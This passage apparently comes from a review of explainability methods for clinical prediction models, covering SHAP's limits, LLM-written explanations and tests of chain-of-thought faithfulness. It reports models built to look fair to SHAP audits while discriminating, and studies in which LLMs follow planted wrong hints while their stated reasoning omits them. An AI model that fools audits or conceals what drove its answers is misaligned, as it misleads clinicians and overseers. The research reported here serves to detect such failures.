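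The global plot also showed that the year of admission was among the important features, though it has nothing to do with any individual patient. Duckworth and colleagues attribute this to hospital policy and the disruption of the pandemic. Around March 2022, the share of patients leaving on Pathways 1 and 3 shifted, probably because discharge policy had changed. A contribution from the year gives a nurse nothing to look up, but it shows the hospital that the model has learned patterns of practice that may not last. The study used past records from a single hospital, and the team had not yet built the predictions and explanations into a screen that staff could use.

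## What mathematical results say SHAP can and cannot tell a clinician

Shapley values are unique only for a given value function, and researchers have proposed several. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) reviewed the value functions then in use and found that they give very different results. They concluded that the uniqueness theorem does not justify choosing any one of them.

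### One patient, two explanations

Suppose a model puts the risk of deterioration at 0.5 for patients with high lactate and at 0.1 for everyone else. Half of the patients have high lactate, so the average risk is 0.3. The record also contains creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. In this hospital, creatinine is high exactly when lactate is high, but the model does not use it. For a patient with both results high, the predicted risk is 0.2 above average, and SHAP divides that difference among the features.

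The interventional and conditional value functions differ only when creatinine is known and lactate isn't. The interventional version draws the missing lactate from all reference patients, half of whom have high lactate. The conditional version draws it only from patients whose creatinine is also high, and all of them have high lactate.

| Features known | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
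| None | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Lactate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Creatinine | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the interventional version, lactate adds 0.2 in either order and creatinine adds nothing, so their SHAP values are 0.2 and 0. Under the conditional version, whichever result comes first adds 0.2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets a value of 0.1.

The null-player property doesn't rule out credit for creatinine, because it applies to the value function rather than to the model. In the conditional version, learning the creatinine value changes the expected output because it reveals the lactate value. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains this using an example with the same structure. Both explanations therefore satisfy all of Shapley's properties.

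### The case for each version

Janzing and colleagues argue for the interventional version. They treat the model as a device whose inputs cause its output, and ask how the output changes when someone sets one input and leaves the others alone. Setting creatinine doesn't change the output, so creatinine should get a SHAP value of zero.

Conditional SHAP values can mislead an auditor. Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a model to data from 442 patients with diabetes to predict how far the disease would progress in a year. The fitting procedure kept body mass index, blood pressure and one blood test, and dropped the other seven features, including sex. Conditional SHAP values still gave credit to all seven, so an auditor checking whether the model used patients' sex would have wrongly concluded that it did.

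Conditional values are also hard to estimate. Few patients share exactly the same laboratory results, and if each of a patient's values is unique in the data, averaging over exact matches gives all features equal credit, regardless of the model. Software has to average over near matches instead, and the result depends on how close a match must be.

The main objection to the interventional version is that it runs the model on impossible patients. In the example above, half of the records it builds around the patient's creatinine combine a high creatinine with a normal lactate, which no patient in this hospital has. This does no harm if the model ignores creatinine. But if a model used both results, its training data would include no such patients, and its unreliable predictions for them would affect the explanation. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based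 explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of features computed from other features. Body mass index is a clinical case, since an artificial record can contain a height, weight and index that are inconsistent. Sarpong and Commey report that Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the conditional version for this reason in risk management, where highly correlated features could otherwise get implausibly large attributions.

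A dishonest developer could exploit the same weakness. Kumar and colleagues report that Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminate on realistic records but behave fairly on the artificial ones KernelSHAP creates, which makes the explanation look fair. A hospital therefore cannot treat a vendor's SHAP charts as proof that a model ignores a given attribute, and has to test the model's outputs on data from real patients.

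Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied that neither interventional nor conditional SHAP is right in general and that the choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they ranked the features of loan applicants by SHAP value and set them to their averages one at a time, in that order. The model's predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because the conditional one spread credit to features the model barely used. In another, they took gene activity from patients with leukaemia and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, because it still gave some credit to a relevant gene when the model relied on a correlated one instead. They also suggested using conditional values to detect when a model uses an excluded attribute indirectly, through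 features correlated with it, though they conceded that a simple correlation analysis can do this too.

A nurse who asks why an alert fired is asking about the model, which is a reason to use the interventional version. A researcher looking for measurements that carry information about deterioration has a reason to prefer the conditional version. Either may end up with whichever version the software uses by default. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP have switched their default to the interventional version, but calls the choice "not a settled matter".

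### When two inputs carry the same information

Kumar and colleagues prove that adding a redundant column can change a conditional explanation even though the model's predictions stay the same. For the three-feature patient, considering only lactate and age, the risk is 0.10 with nothing known, 0.30 with lactate, 0.15 with age and 0.40 with both. SHAP gives lactate 0.225 and age 0.075. If the hospital adds creatinine as an exact copy of lactate, lactate and creatinine get 0.108 each and age rises to 0.083, although the patient and her risk are unchanged. Lactate's value falls by about half, and the two copies together get less than lactate had alone.

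The interventional version avoids this, but its explanations can change when the model is retrained. Suppose a hospital trains its model twice, and the first model uses lactate while the second uses creatinine. The two models make the same prediction for every real patient, yet one chart shows lactate as the reason and the other shows creatinine. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when equally good models rely on different members of a correlated pair, no ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. A computer has checked the four-line core proof. On a ward, completeness may be the easiest property to give up, for instance by showing lactate and creatinine as one bar.

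### Why a SHAP value is not treatment advice

Both value functions describe the model, not what would happen to the patient if a doctor changed something. This matters most when the inputs include a treatment. *Prediction of American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* describes a model that reads notes written before surgery and predicts how ill the patient is on the anaesthetists' standard scale. SHAP values showed that a mention of heparin injected under the skin raised the predicted severity. Bed-bound inpatients often get this drug to prevent clots, and inpatients are generally sicker than same-day surgery patients. Mentions of ertapenem, a broad-spectrum antibiotic, had a similar effect on the prediction.

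The explanation is informative because it shows that the model is using an indirect sign of illness. But a doctor who concluded that heparin was harming the patient, and stopped the drug, would lower the predicted severity while raising the risk of a clot. The word "interventional" makes this mistake easier because it suggests a clinical experiment. Janzing and colleagues are explicit that the intervention takes place inside the computer. It changes an entry in the record without affecting the patient.

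*ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) distinguishes the prognostic question of which features drive a predicted risk from questions about treatment, which need other models. A treatment-effect model estimates how much better a patient would do with a drug than without it. Researchers have used SHAP on such models to find which characteristics are associated with a larger predicted benefit, but the explanation's reliability still depends on the model's assumptions about how treated and untreated patients differ. Some clinical papers now print a warning about interpreting SHAP beside their charts, including *Interpretable machine learning for early prediction of sepsis-induced coagulopathy*, which covers a model that predicts a clotting disorder.

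### Guessing how the model would respond

A large positive SHAP value for lactate does not necessarily mean that a higher lactate would raise the model's predicted risk. Suppose a model uses lactate alone, and its average prediction is 0.3 but it predicts 0.5 for this patient. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the patient's prediction and the average, so the value for lactate is 0.2. It is 0.2 whether the predicted risk is rising, flat or falling at her lactate level.

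Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model whose output is 2 − (*x* − 1)², where *x* has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone with *x* = 1 gets a SHAP value of +2, yet any change in *x* would lower the output. They also show that when a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, SHAP gives every feature the same share, however extreme one of them is.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which *PNAS* published in 2024, turned this into a general result. It covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is Shapley's efficiency property under another name, and linearity means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's value depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does integrated gradients, a method for neural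 networks. The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- The feature varies continuously around the patient's value, and some reference patients lie outside the range of interest. For a lactate of 4, the range might be 3.5 to 4.5.
- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any given way within that range and to follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are.

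Now someone looks at the attributions and has to decide between two descriptions of the model, say that its risk rises with lactate near this patient or that it falls. Let sensitivity and specificity be the rates at which the decision is right for the least favourable model of each kind. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

No rule for reading the SHAP chart can guarantee better results than a coin toss, which already reaches this limit. The proof works by building two models that behave in opposite ways near the patient, then adjusting how each behaves far from that patient, among the reference patients, until both give the same SHAP value.

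Worst cases can be rare, so the paper also looks at averages. In a simple family of models, each a curve in one feature, the SHAP value has the wrong sign for between a quarter and a half of them. The researchers also trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, none of them clinical. They tested whether explanation methods could be used to determine if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example, such as LIME, did much better on some of the tabular data, but not on images.

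The theorem as worded doesn't cover models made of decision trees, such as eCARTv5, because their outputs change in steps. But the lactate example works just as well with steps, so the warning applies to them too.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing the model directly by changing the input many times and recording the output. They calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to determine whether a model responds to small changes in ten features at once, with over 90% sensitivity and no false positives, provided that its output cannot change too abruptly. For a single feature, their formula gives only about five runs. A screen that plots predicted risk against lactate for this patient, with everything else fixed, would therefore show how the model responds to lactate and require little computation. The curve would still describe only the model, and parts of it could be based on combinations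 of values that no patient could have.

### Irrelevant features with higher scores

Huang and Marques-Silva raised a different objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), showing that even exactly computed Shapley values can give zero to a feature that determines the prediction and a larger score to one that makes no difference. For example, suppose a model ignores heart rate in patients with a pacemaker, because the pacemaker controls the heartbeat. Heart rate would make no difference to the prediction for these patients, but it could still get a nonzero Shapley value.

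| Predicted risk | Normal heart rate | Fast heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| No pacemaker | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Pacemaker | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Half of the patients have a pacemaker and, independently, half have a fast heart rate. The average predicted risk is 0.35, and the prediction for a patient with both is 0.40. If SHAP adds the pacemaker first, the risk rises from 0.35 to 0.40 and adding heart rate doesn't change it. If SHAP adds heart rate first, the risk rises to 0.45 and the pacemaker then lowers it to 0.40. SHAP averages the two orders, so the pacemaker's contributions of +0.05 and −0.05 cancel and its SHAP value is zero. Heart rate gets a value of 0.05, although no change in heart rate would alter this patient's prediction.

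*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) analyses a model with the same structure. The proofs extend well beyond toy cases. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) covers yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, and *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) covers smooth models, in which a small change of input can cause only a small change of output. The proofs show only that such models exist, and the 2023 paper leaves open how common they are. Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that build on SHAP, but an existence proof is not enough to justify that.

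The dispute is partly about what "important" means. SHAP compares the patient with the average, and a fast heart rate raises the expected risk when nothing else is known about the patient. The critics ask which features guarantee the output. Whichever meaning a clinician prefers, a bar of zero may hide two effects that cancel. Without the pacemaker, the model would put this patient's risk at 0.50.

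In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) trace the problem to the value function and keep Shapley's formula. Their corrected value function is 1 if a group of features guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't, which gives the pacemaker a score of 1 and heart rate a score of 0. The corrected scores no longer divide up the risk, and when the output is a number, someone has to decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same. With a tolerance of 0.15, risks of 0.40 and 0.50 would count as the same, so a fast heart rate would also guarantee the output and each feature would score one half. In *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index*, Huang, Létoffé and Marques-Silva (2025) found that the corrected scores also neglect groups of features that don't guarantee the output. Their replacement scores measure how well each feature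 rules out inputs that would change the output.

### Abductive explanations

The guarantee behind these corrections can itself serve as an explanation. An abductive explanation is a set of the patient's features that guarantees the model's output whatever values the other features take. Removing any feature from the set would break the guarantee. For the pacemaker patient, the set contains only "has a pacemaker". Unlike an Anchors rule, an abductive explanation must hold without exception.

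Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, apply the idea to diagnosis. Some findings are enough on their own for doctors to diagnose a disease. When a patient has such a finding, their method searches for an explanation of the model's positive diagnosis that leaves it out. If one exists, the model could have reached the right answer without the finding, and they class the case as misaligned. This standard is strict, because a model that recognised the disease equally well from two separate sets of symptoms would fail it, although many doctors would welcome a second way to recognise the disease.

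Guaranteeing that irrelevant features score zero can take a lot of computation. Fast algorithms exist for several types of model, but *Shapley Revisited* (2025) notes that even deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard for some very simple classifiers, which means that no known method stays fast as the number of features grows. Any score with this guarantee has the same problem. For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues check the guarantee only against a sample of inputs, such as the training data, so it may not hold for a new patient outside the sample.

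Abductive explanations also have drawbacks for the reader. One patient can have many of them, and a full guarantee covers even impossible combinations of results, which may force extra features into the list. The list gives no measure of each feature's influence, so it cannot show whether lactate mattered more than age. The guarantee applies only to what the model will output, and that output may be wrong.

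### How far the results reach

Each of these theorems concerns a particular use of SHAP, so none of them makes it useless. Bilodeau and colleagues say that no impossibility result can be fully general, because most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly. In a linear model, a feature's interventional SHAP value is its coefficient multiplied by the patient's value minus the average. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) makes the same exception for any model that adds up separate functions of its features. For other models, it warns that a doctor may wrongly expect similar patients to have similar SHAP values, and that even a tidy plot of SHAP value against age can misrepresent how the prediction changes with age.

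Developers can use SHAP without a guarantee, because a surprising bar in a SHAP chart gives them a reason to investigate and they can then settle the matter by other means. At Southampton, the year of admission was one such bar. Kumar and colleagues accept that SHAP may help in this way, but they also cite a study by Kaur and colleagues (2020) in which data scientists misunderstood SHAP charts and still used them to judge whether a model was ready for use.

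### Rudin's case for interpretable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin draws a more radical conclusion in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. It must therefore be wrong for some patients, and users can't tell which. She also rejects the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. When the inputs are meaningful measurements, many models usually predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. She concludes that developers should look for a simple model, even though finding a good short rule list or points score can take more computation and expertise than training an opaque model.

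eCARTv5 clearly outperformed NEWS, but this is weak evidence against her argument because eCARTv5 also uses far more data. A fair test would give modern interpretable methods the same inputs. Her argument is harder to apply to X-rays and free text, where a single pixel or word means little. A hospital that buys its software may also have no interpretable version to choose.

A readable model also solves fewer problems than it seems to. Anyone can see that a points score subtracts points for asthma, but someone still has to recognise that as a fault. If lactate and creatinine carry the same information, which of them the model uses is as arbitrary in a readable model as in an opaque one. People also don't necessarily catch more errors when they can read the model. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) in which participants who saw a clear model with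 few features could predict its output better but were worse at noticing when it had made a sizeable mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

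## How natural-language explanations are produced, and whether they give the model's reasons

A clinician reading a SHAP chart has to turn its bars into a statement about the patient. Software can write that statement in four ways. A template can insert the SHAP values into fixed sentences, or a language model can reword them more freely. A language model can also receive the patient's data and another model's prediction, without any attributions, and write a justification for the prediction. Or it can answer the clinical question itself and explain its own answer. These explanations may look alike, but some copy the predictive model's SHAP values exactly, while others share only the predicted label with it.

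### Filling in a template

Rago and colleagues wrote a template that, for the woman with difficulty swallowing, produces lines such as "difficulty swallowing increased this risk by 30.793% (relative to no difficulty swallowing)". The program takes the six largest Occlusion-1 values, chooses "increased" or "decreased" based on each value's sign, and fills in the number and the reference value. The same patient always gets the same text, and anyone who can read the code can check it.

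A templated explanation is wrong when its fixed words misdescribe the number. Difficulty swallowing raises QCancer's estimate of this woman's risk from 1.1% to 31.9%, so the 30.793 here is in percentage points. Someone who reads it as a relative increase will think the risk rose by less than a third, when it was multiplied by about 29.

SHAP values are harder to put into words. A template for the three-feature patient could produce this:

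> The model estimates this patient's risk of deterioration at 52%, compared with an average of 10% for the reference patients. SHAP assigns 26.5 of the 42 extra percentage points to her lactate, 9 to her age and 6.5 to her heart rate.

This is accurate, but it doesn't explain what "assigns" means, and the obvious ways of making it plainer are wrong:

- "Her lactate alone raised the predicted risk by 26.5 points." On its own, lactate raises it by 20.
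- "With an ordinary lactate, her predicted risk would be 26.5 points lower." It would be 34 points lower.
- "Her lactate raised her risk of deterioration by 26.5 points." This is a claim about her body, and SHAP describes only the model.

An accurate sentence about a SHAP value would have to mention the averaging over every order of adding the features, and few nurses could use that during a shift. Rago and colleagues therefore tested SHAP only as a chart, although they tested Occlusion-1 both as a chart and as text. They argue that SHAP has no intuitive interpretation in words, and that a simplified sentence might misrepresent the method and make the test unfair.

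### Adding clinical interpretation

Suppose the patient's lactate is 4.2 mmol/L and her heart rate is 118. A doctor might find this version more useful:

> The model estimates this patient's risk of deterioration at 52%, mainly because of her lactate of 4.2 mmol/L. A high lactate with a fast heart rate suggests that her tissues are short of oxygen, possibly because of sepsis. Repeat the lactate and look for a source of infection.

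| Statement | Origin |
|---|---|
| The risk is 52% | The model's output |
| Lactate is the main reason | The model, through SHAP and the chosen reference patients |
| Lactate is 4.2 mmol/L | The patient's record |
| Her tissues are short of oxygen, possibly because of sepsis | Medical knowledge |
| Repeat the lactate and look for infection | Medical knowledge and hospital policy |

The model has no input or output for sepsis. The phrase "with a fast heart rate" could also mislead, because it implies that the model combined the two findings. The model does add six points of risk for that combination, but a reader can't tell this from the three SHAP values. The medical statements may be correct even if the prediction is wrong, so a doctor's agreement with them doesn't confirm the 52% prediction.

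Developers can control such additions by writing them down in advance. *Proof-Grounded Patient-Specific Clinical Explanations from Knowledge-Graph Reasoning* (Das, Sil and Sarkar, 2026) describes an engine that does this for dengue, malaria and influenza. It uses a knowledge graph, a network of coded links between diseases and their findings. The engine turns a patient's record into a list of facts, applies fixed rules to them and prints a report that names the rules and sources. It can recommend a confirmatory test only if the result is missing from the record and a policy list permits that test for that disease. One patient's record contained signs of dengue, no result for a dengue antigen or PCR test, and a white-cell result that did not support dengue. The engine distinguishes unsupportive results from missing ones, so the white-cell result could not trigger a new test.

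Das and colleagues audited reports on 11,289 patients. All 203,202 numbers they compared matched the system's original output. The labels for whether a finding was present agreed in 99.29% of 1.7 million records, and the 12,117 disagreements came from five recurring conflicts in terminology. A checking program caught all 450 errors that they planted in a sample of 90 reports. Treating incompletely recorded findings as missing changed the recommended actions in 20 of the 90 reports and removed ten recommendations for urgent review.

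These figures show that the reports are consistent with the system's data and rules, but not that the rules are medically sound. Das and colleagues state that "clinical correctness and utility require separate evaluation", and clinicians reviewed only the recommendation policy. The engine's text comes entirely from fixed code. Das and colleagues suggest that a language model could later phrase the permitted facts more fluently, but they have not tested whether it would keep to those facts.

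### Rewriting SHAP values with a language model

Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, used a language model to write reports on abnormal heartbeats. Their system works as follows:

1. Software measures 40 features of each heartbeat, such as the duration of the QRS complex, the spike on the electrocardiogram as the heart's lower chambers activate.
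2. A gradient-boosted tree model classifies the beat, and SHAP calculates the contribution of each feature.
3. The software builds a prompt from the predicted label, the model's confidence, the base value and the features with the largest SHAP values, usually three to five. It includes the measurement and direction of effect for each feature.
4. The language model writes a report with the decision, the main drivers, a short clinical interpretation and cautions. The prompt instructs it to use only the evidence supplied and to add no unsupported diagnoses.

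The numbers in the prompt tie the text to the prediction, but the language model can still reverse a sign, leave out a feature or present a contribution as a cause. In one published example, the classifier labelled a beat an anomaly with 92% confidence, largely because of a QRS duration of 162 milliseconds and an inverted T wave. The report called these findings "strong indicators of a Premature Ventricular Contraction", an extra beat that starts in the lower chambers. A cardiologist would probably agree, but the prediction was only "anomaly", so the diagnosis seems to have come from the language model's medical knowledge. A program could compare the numbers and signs in a report with those in the prompt, but checking the interpretation is much harder.

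Twelve cardiologists rated the reports. Eleven found the explanation of a normal beat plausible, ten found the explanation of an abnormal beat clear, and eleven agreed that the report increased their trust. Nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. With so few raters, the 95% confidence interval for the share who reported increased trust runs from 61.5% to 99.8%.

User ratings cannot establish whether an explanation gives the model's reasons, even in a larger survey. Cardiologists know whether a wide QRS complex suggests an extra beat, but they might have given the same ratings to a report written from the electrocardiogram alone. Increased trust is useful only when the prediction is right, as it was in both published examples. Khalid and colleagues accept that the survey measured perceived clarity, trust and usefulness, not the effect on diagnosis.

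Kandala and colleagues propose a similar system for mental health screening, in which the language model would also receive passages from clinical guidelines. These passages could give clinicians a source to look up for the medical statements, but they don't explain why the model made its prediction. The proposal is untested, and Kandala and colleagues list invented content and unfaithful explanations among its risks.

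### Arguing for another model's prediction

Some systems generate explanations without attributions. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, used GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to explain another model's predictions of whether intensive care patients would die in hospital. GPT-4 first received six example admission notes with their true outcomes. It then received the new patient's note and the predicted outcome, and gave the three best reasons for and against that outcome.

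The predicted outcome is the only link between this text and the predictive model. If a coin toss had produced the same outcome, GPT-4 would have received the same prompt and could have written the same reasons. Asking for reasons against the prediction gives the doctor counterarguments to consider, but those reasons are no more closely linked to the model. Hou and Wang found that the clinicians they surveyed liked this format best, but acknowledge that researchers have questioned the fidelity of explanations from a separate model.

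*Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such reasons agree with SHAP. Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from 2024, received a patient's data from the first day in intensive care and the risk of death that a gradient-boosted tree model had predicted. For 14 patients, the researchers compared the factors in its explanation with the three features that had the largest SHAP values. They scored the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two three-feature lists that share one feature score 0.2. The average score was 0.171, and in half of the cases the lists shared no features. Yet 13 of the 14 explanations matched the predicted level of risk.

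The researchers also split the task into four steps, one of which applied clinical guidelines. The score for use of guidelines rose from 0.143 to 0.762, while the overlap with SHAP fell to 0.077. Fourteen cases are too few to establish a real fall in overlap, but better medical grounding clearly did not bring the text closer to the model's reasons. SHAP is an imperfect measure of those reasons, and current language models are far more capable than Llama 3.2 3B. But a better language model would still have no information about which inputs mattered to the predictive model. It could only make a better guess from medical knowledge, and that guess would be least reliable when the predictive model had learned something medically odd, which is when a doctor most needs the explanation.

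### A model's account of its own answer

A language model's explanation of its own answer may not be an accurate account of how the model produced it. Many models write a chain of thought, a step-by-step line of reasoning, before they answer. That text becomes part of the input the model uses to produce the answer, so it can influence the answer. But it may have no influence, and it may leave out other things that did.

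Reading a model's reasoning cannot show whether that reasoning caused its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in evaluating such reasoning. It notes that reasoning can be complete and medically correct without having caused the answer, so a test of faithfulness has to change something and observe the result.

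*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), which is not specific to medicine, ran one such test by adding cues such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is X" to questions. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model switched to the suggested answer, because they then knew that the cue had influenced it. They checked whether the reasoning acknowledged using the cue, and did not count a mere mention of the professor.

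In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical examination questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each question came with a hint that a wrong option was correct.

| Model | Correct without a hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
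| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 27% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 17% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 15% | 85% | Almost never |

A pattern-matching program searched for mentions of the hint, so it may have missed subtle ones. The hint was also unusually blunt, and a model trained to follow instructions might be expected to accept it. That could explain the wrong answers, but not why the explanations left out the hint. In most of these explanations, a doctor would have found medical reasons for the wrong option and no sign that a hint had prompted it. By contrast, the models' answers to new questions hardly changed when every worked example in the prompt had option B as the correct answer.

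Hints on a real ward, such as a colleague's opinion in a referral letter, are less obvious. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses such hints, including a base rate, a patient's belief and a local practice. A second language model judges whether the hint meaningfully influenced the answer, or whether the reasoning mentioned it only at the end, to check an answer already reached on clinical grounds. The distinction matters because a good doctor also considers a colleague's opinion.

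A cue can also affect the reasoning without appearing in it. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) examined cases where DeepSeek R1-14B, an open reasoning model, gave the planted answer but never mentioned the cue. The researchers tracked the probability of that answer during the reasoning. It typically reached one half about a third of the way through when the cue took the form of evidence, and nearly three-quarters of the way through when the cue only named an answer. They had no matching data for reasoning without a cue, so part of the later rise may be the normal approach to a conclusion.

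### Removing or changing the evidence

Other tests start from the model's stated reasons. Afolabi and colleagues asked models for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer. Removals also corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, which Afolabi and colleagues took as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. For ChatGPT-5, however, the correction rate is based on only eight questions, because it answered the other 92 correctly before any removal.

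Bolla and colleagues applied their deletion test to six models and 150 examination questions. Removing a cited clinical concept changed the answer in 23.3% of cases, ranging from 13% for MiniMax-M2.5 to 33% for a version of DeepSeek-R1. Removing a cited symptom changed the answer 19.2% of the time, the lowest rate of any clinical category. The models agreed with one another on 81% of answers, but the concepts they cited overlapped little, with an average Jaccard index of 0.088 between any two models' lists. A second model that reaches the same diagnosis therefore does not confirm the first model's reasons.

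Removing facts that a model had cited changed its answer more often when the answer had been wrong (39.8%) than when it had been right (21.2%). Bolla and colleagues suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But easy questions often contain several clues that are each enough for the right answer, and an uncertain answer may change whichever fact the researchers remove. They also found that cited facts mattered less often when a model answered more consistently, which fits both explanations. Removing uncited facts for comparison would help to distinguish the two.

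*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined how a model's reasoning changes when the case is edited. Some edits reversed a finding, such as "reports fever" to "does not report fever", and others changed the patient's age or sex. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B chose acetazolamide when asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. After the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", the model still reasoned about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

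Across 11 open models, the reasoning did not mention the edit to the question and the answer did not change in 72.9% of cases. In about another 17%, the answer changed but the reasoning did not mention the edit. Keeping the original answer was usually not a mistake, since two clinicians who checked 197 edited questions judged it still defensible in 98.5% of them. The reasoning was still a poor guide to the case, because a doctor could read it without learning that the patient had no fever. A model might take account of an edit without repeating the new word, but the 72.9% figure was similar, at 74.3%, when a second language model judged the reasoning by its meaning.

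Xu and colleagues also altered the reasoning, such as by deleting a step or cutting the text short, and had the models continue from there. The median change in accuracy across 14 models was about zero. They call reasoning "decorative" if it does not drive the answer, and "unfaithful" if it also misdescribes what did. Their tests cannot show that reasoning is unfaithful. The tests with planted hints come closer, because the researchers know of an influence that the explanation leaves out. Decorative reasoning may still help a doctor check an answer, as a textbook passage would, provided that nobody treats it as a record of how the model reached that answer.

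All of these figures come from multiple-choice questions and are strong evidence only for the models tested. The strongest of those models, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. The two later studies, by Bolla and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, relied mainly on smaller open models. Xu and colleagues stored only the answers from their three commercial models, so the 72.9% does not cover those models. None of the three studies tested the leading commercial models of late 2026, whose explanations may be more or less faithful.

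## Computational tests of explanation methods against clinical criteria

Bolla and colleagues tested a language model's reasons by deleting one cited fact at a time. An attribution method ranks all of a model's inputs, so researchers can delete them in order of claimed importance and measure how fast the output falls. They can also add noise to the input, compare a heat map with a doctor's outline, or compare two methods with each other. Apart from drawing the outlines, none of this needs clinicians, and one test can cover thousands of patients. However, small choices in the set-up can change which method scores best.

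### A deletion test, step by step

A typical deletion test works as follows:

1. Rank the inputs from most to least important according to the explanation.
2. Replace the first input with a neutral value, such as the average, and record the model's output.
3. Continue down the ranking until no input is left.
4. Average the drops in output, and compare the result with that of a random order.

For the three-feature patient, SHAP ranks lactate first, age second and heart rate third. The table shows her predicted risk as the inputs disappear.

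| Inputs deleted | SHAP's order | Random order, on average | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| One | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Two | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| All three | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average drop | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.25 |

SHAP passes the deletion test because removing features in its order of importance lowers the model's output more, on average, than removing them in random order. Researchers call this average drop the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and restores the most important parts first.

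The test checks only the ranking, so Occlusion-1, which puts the three features in the same order, would get the same score even though its values add up to 0.60 instead of 0.42. Redundant inputs can also make a correct explanation look wrong. If either of two infection markers is enough to trigger an alert, deleting one changes nothing. The replacement value can affect the result too. When black squares cover parts of an X-ray, a model trained without such images may change its output because the image is unfamiliar, whatever the squares cover. If the test fills the gaps with values from the same reference patients that SHAP uses, it shares SHAP's assumptions and favours SHAP.

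A measure called infidelity uses the sizes of the attributions as well as their order:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_e\Bigl[\bigl(e \cdot g(x) - (f(x) - f(x-e))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here *f* is the model, *g*(*x*) is the list of attributions for input *x*, and *e* is a random change to the input. Infidelity is zero if the attributions predict exactly how the output responds to every such change. SHAP values need not predict responses to small changes, so a poor score may only mean that infidelity measures something SHAP values don't.

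### Measuring stability, localisation and agreement

The matching measure of stability is sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation that any sufficiently small change *e* in the input can cause:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \max_{\|e\| \le r} \|g(x+e) - g(x)\|$$

Lower scores are better, but a useless heat map that is identical for every patient would get the best possible score of zero. A faithful explanation also has to change when the model's behaviour changes.

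Localisation tests compare a heat map with the region a doctor has outlined. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area the two share by the total area they cover together. Two regions of equal size that share two-thirds of their area score 0.5. These tests measure plausibility, because the outline shows where the disease is, which may not be what the model used.

To compare two methods, researchers often count how many features their top-three or top-five lists share. Some overlap is due to chance: with ten inputs, two random top-five lists share 2.5 features on average. Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking instead:

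$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

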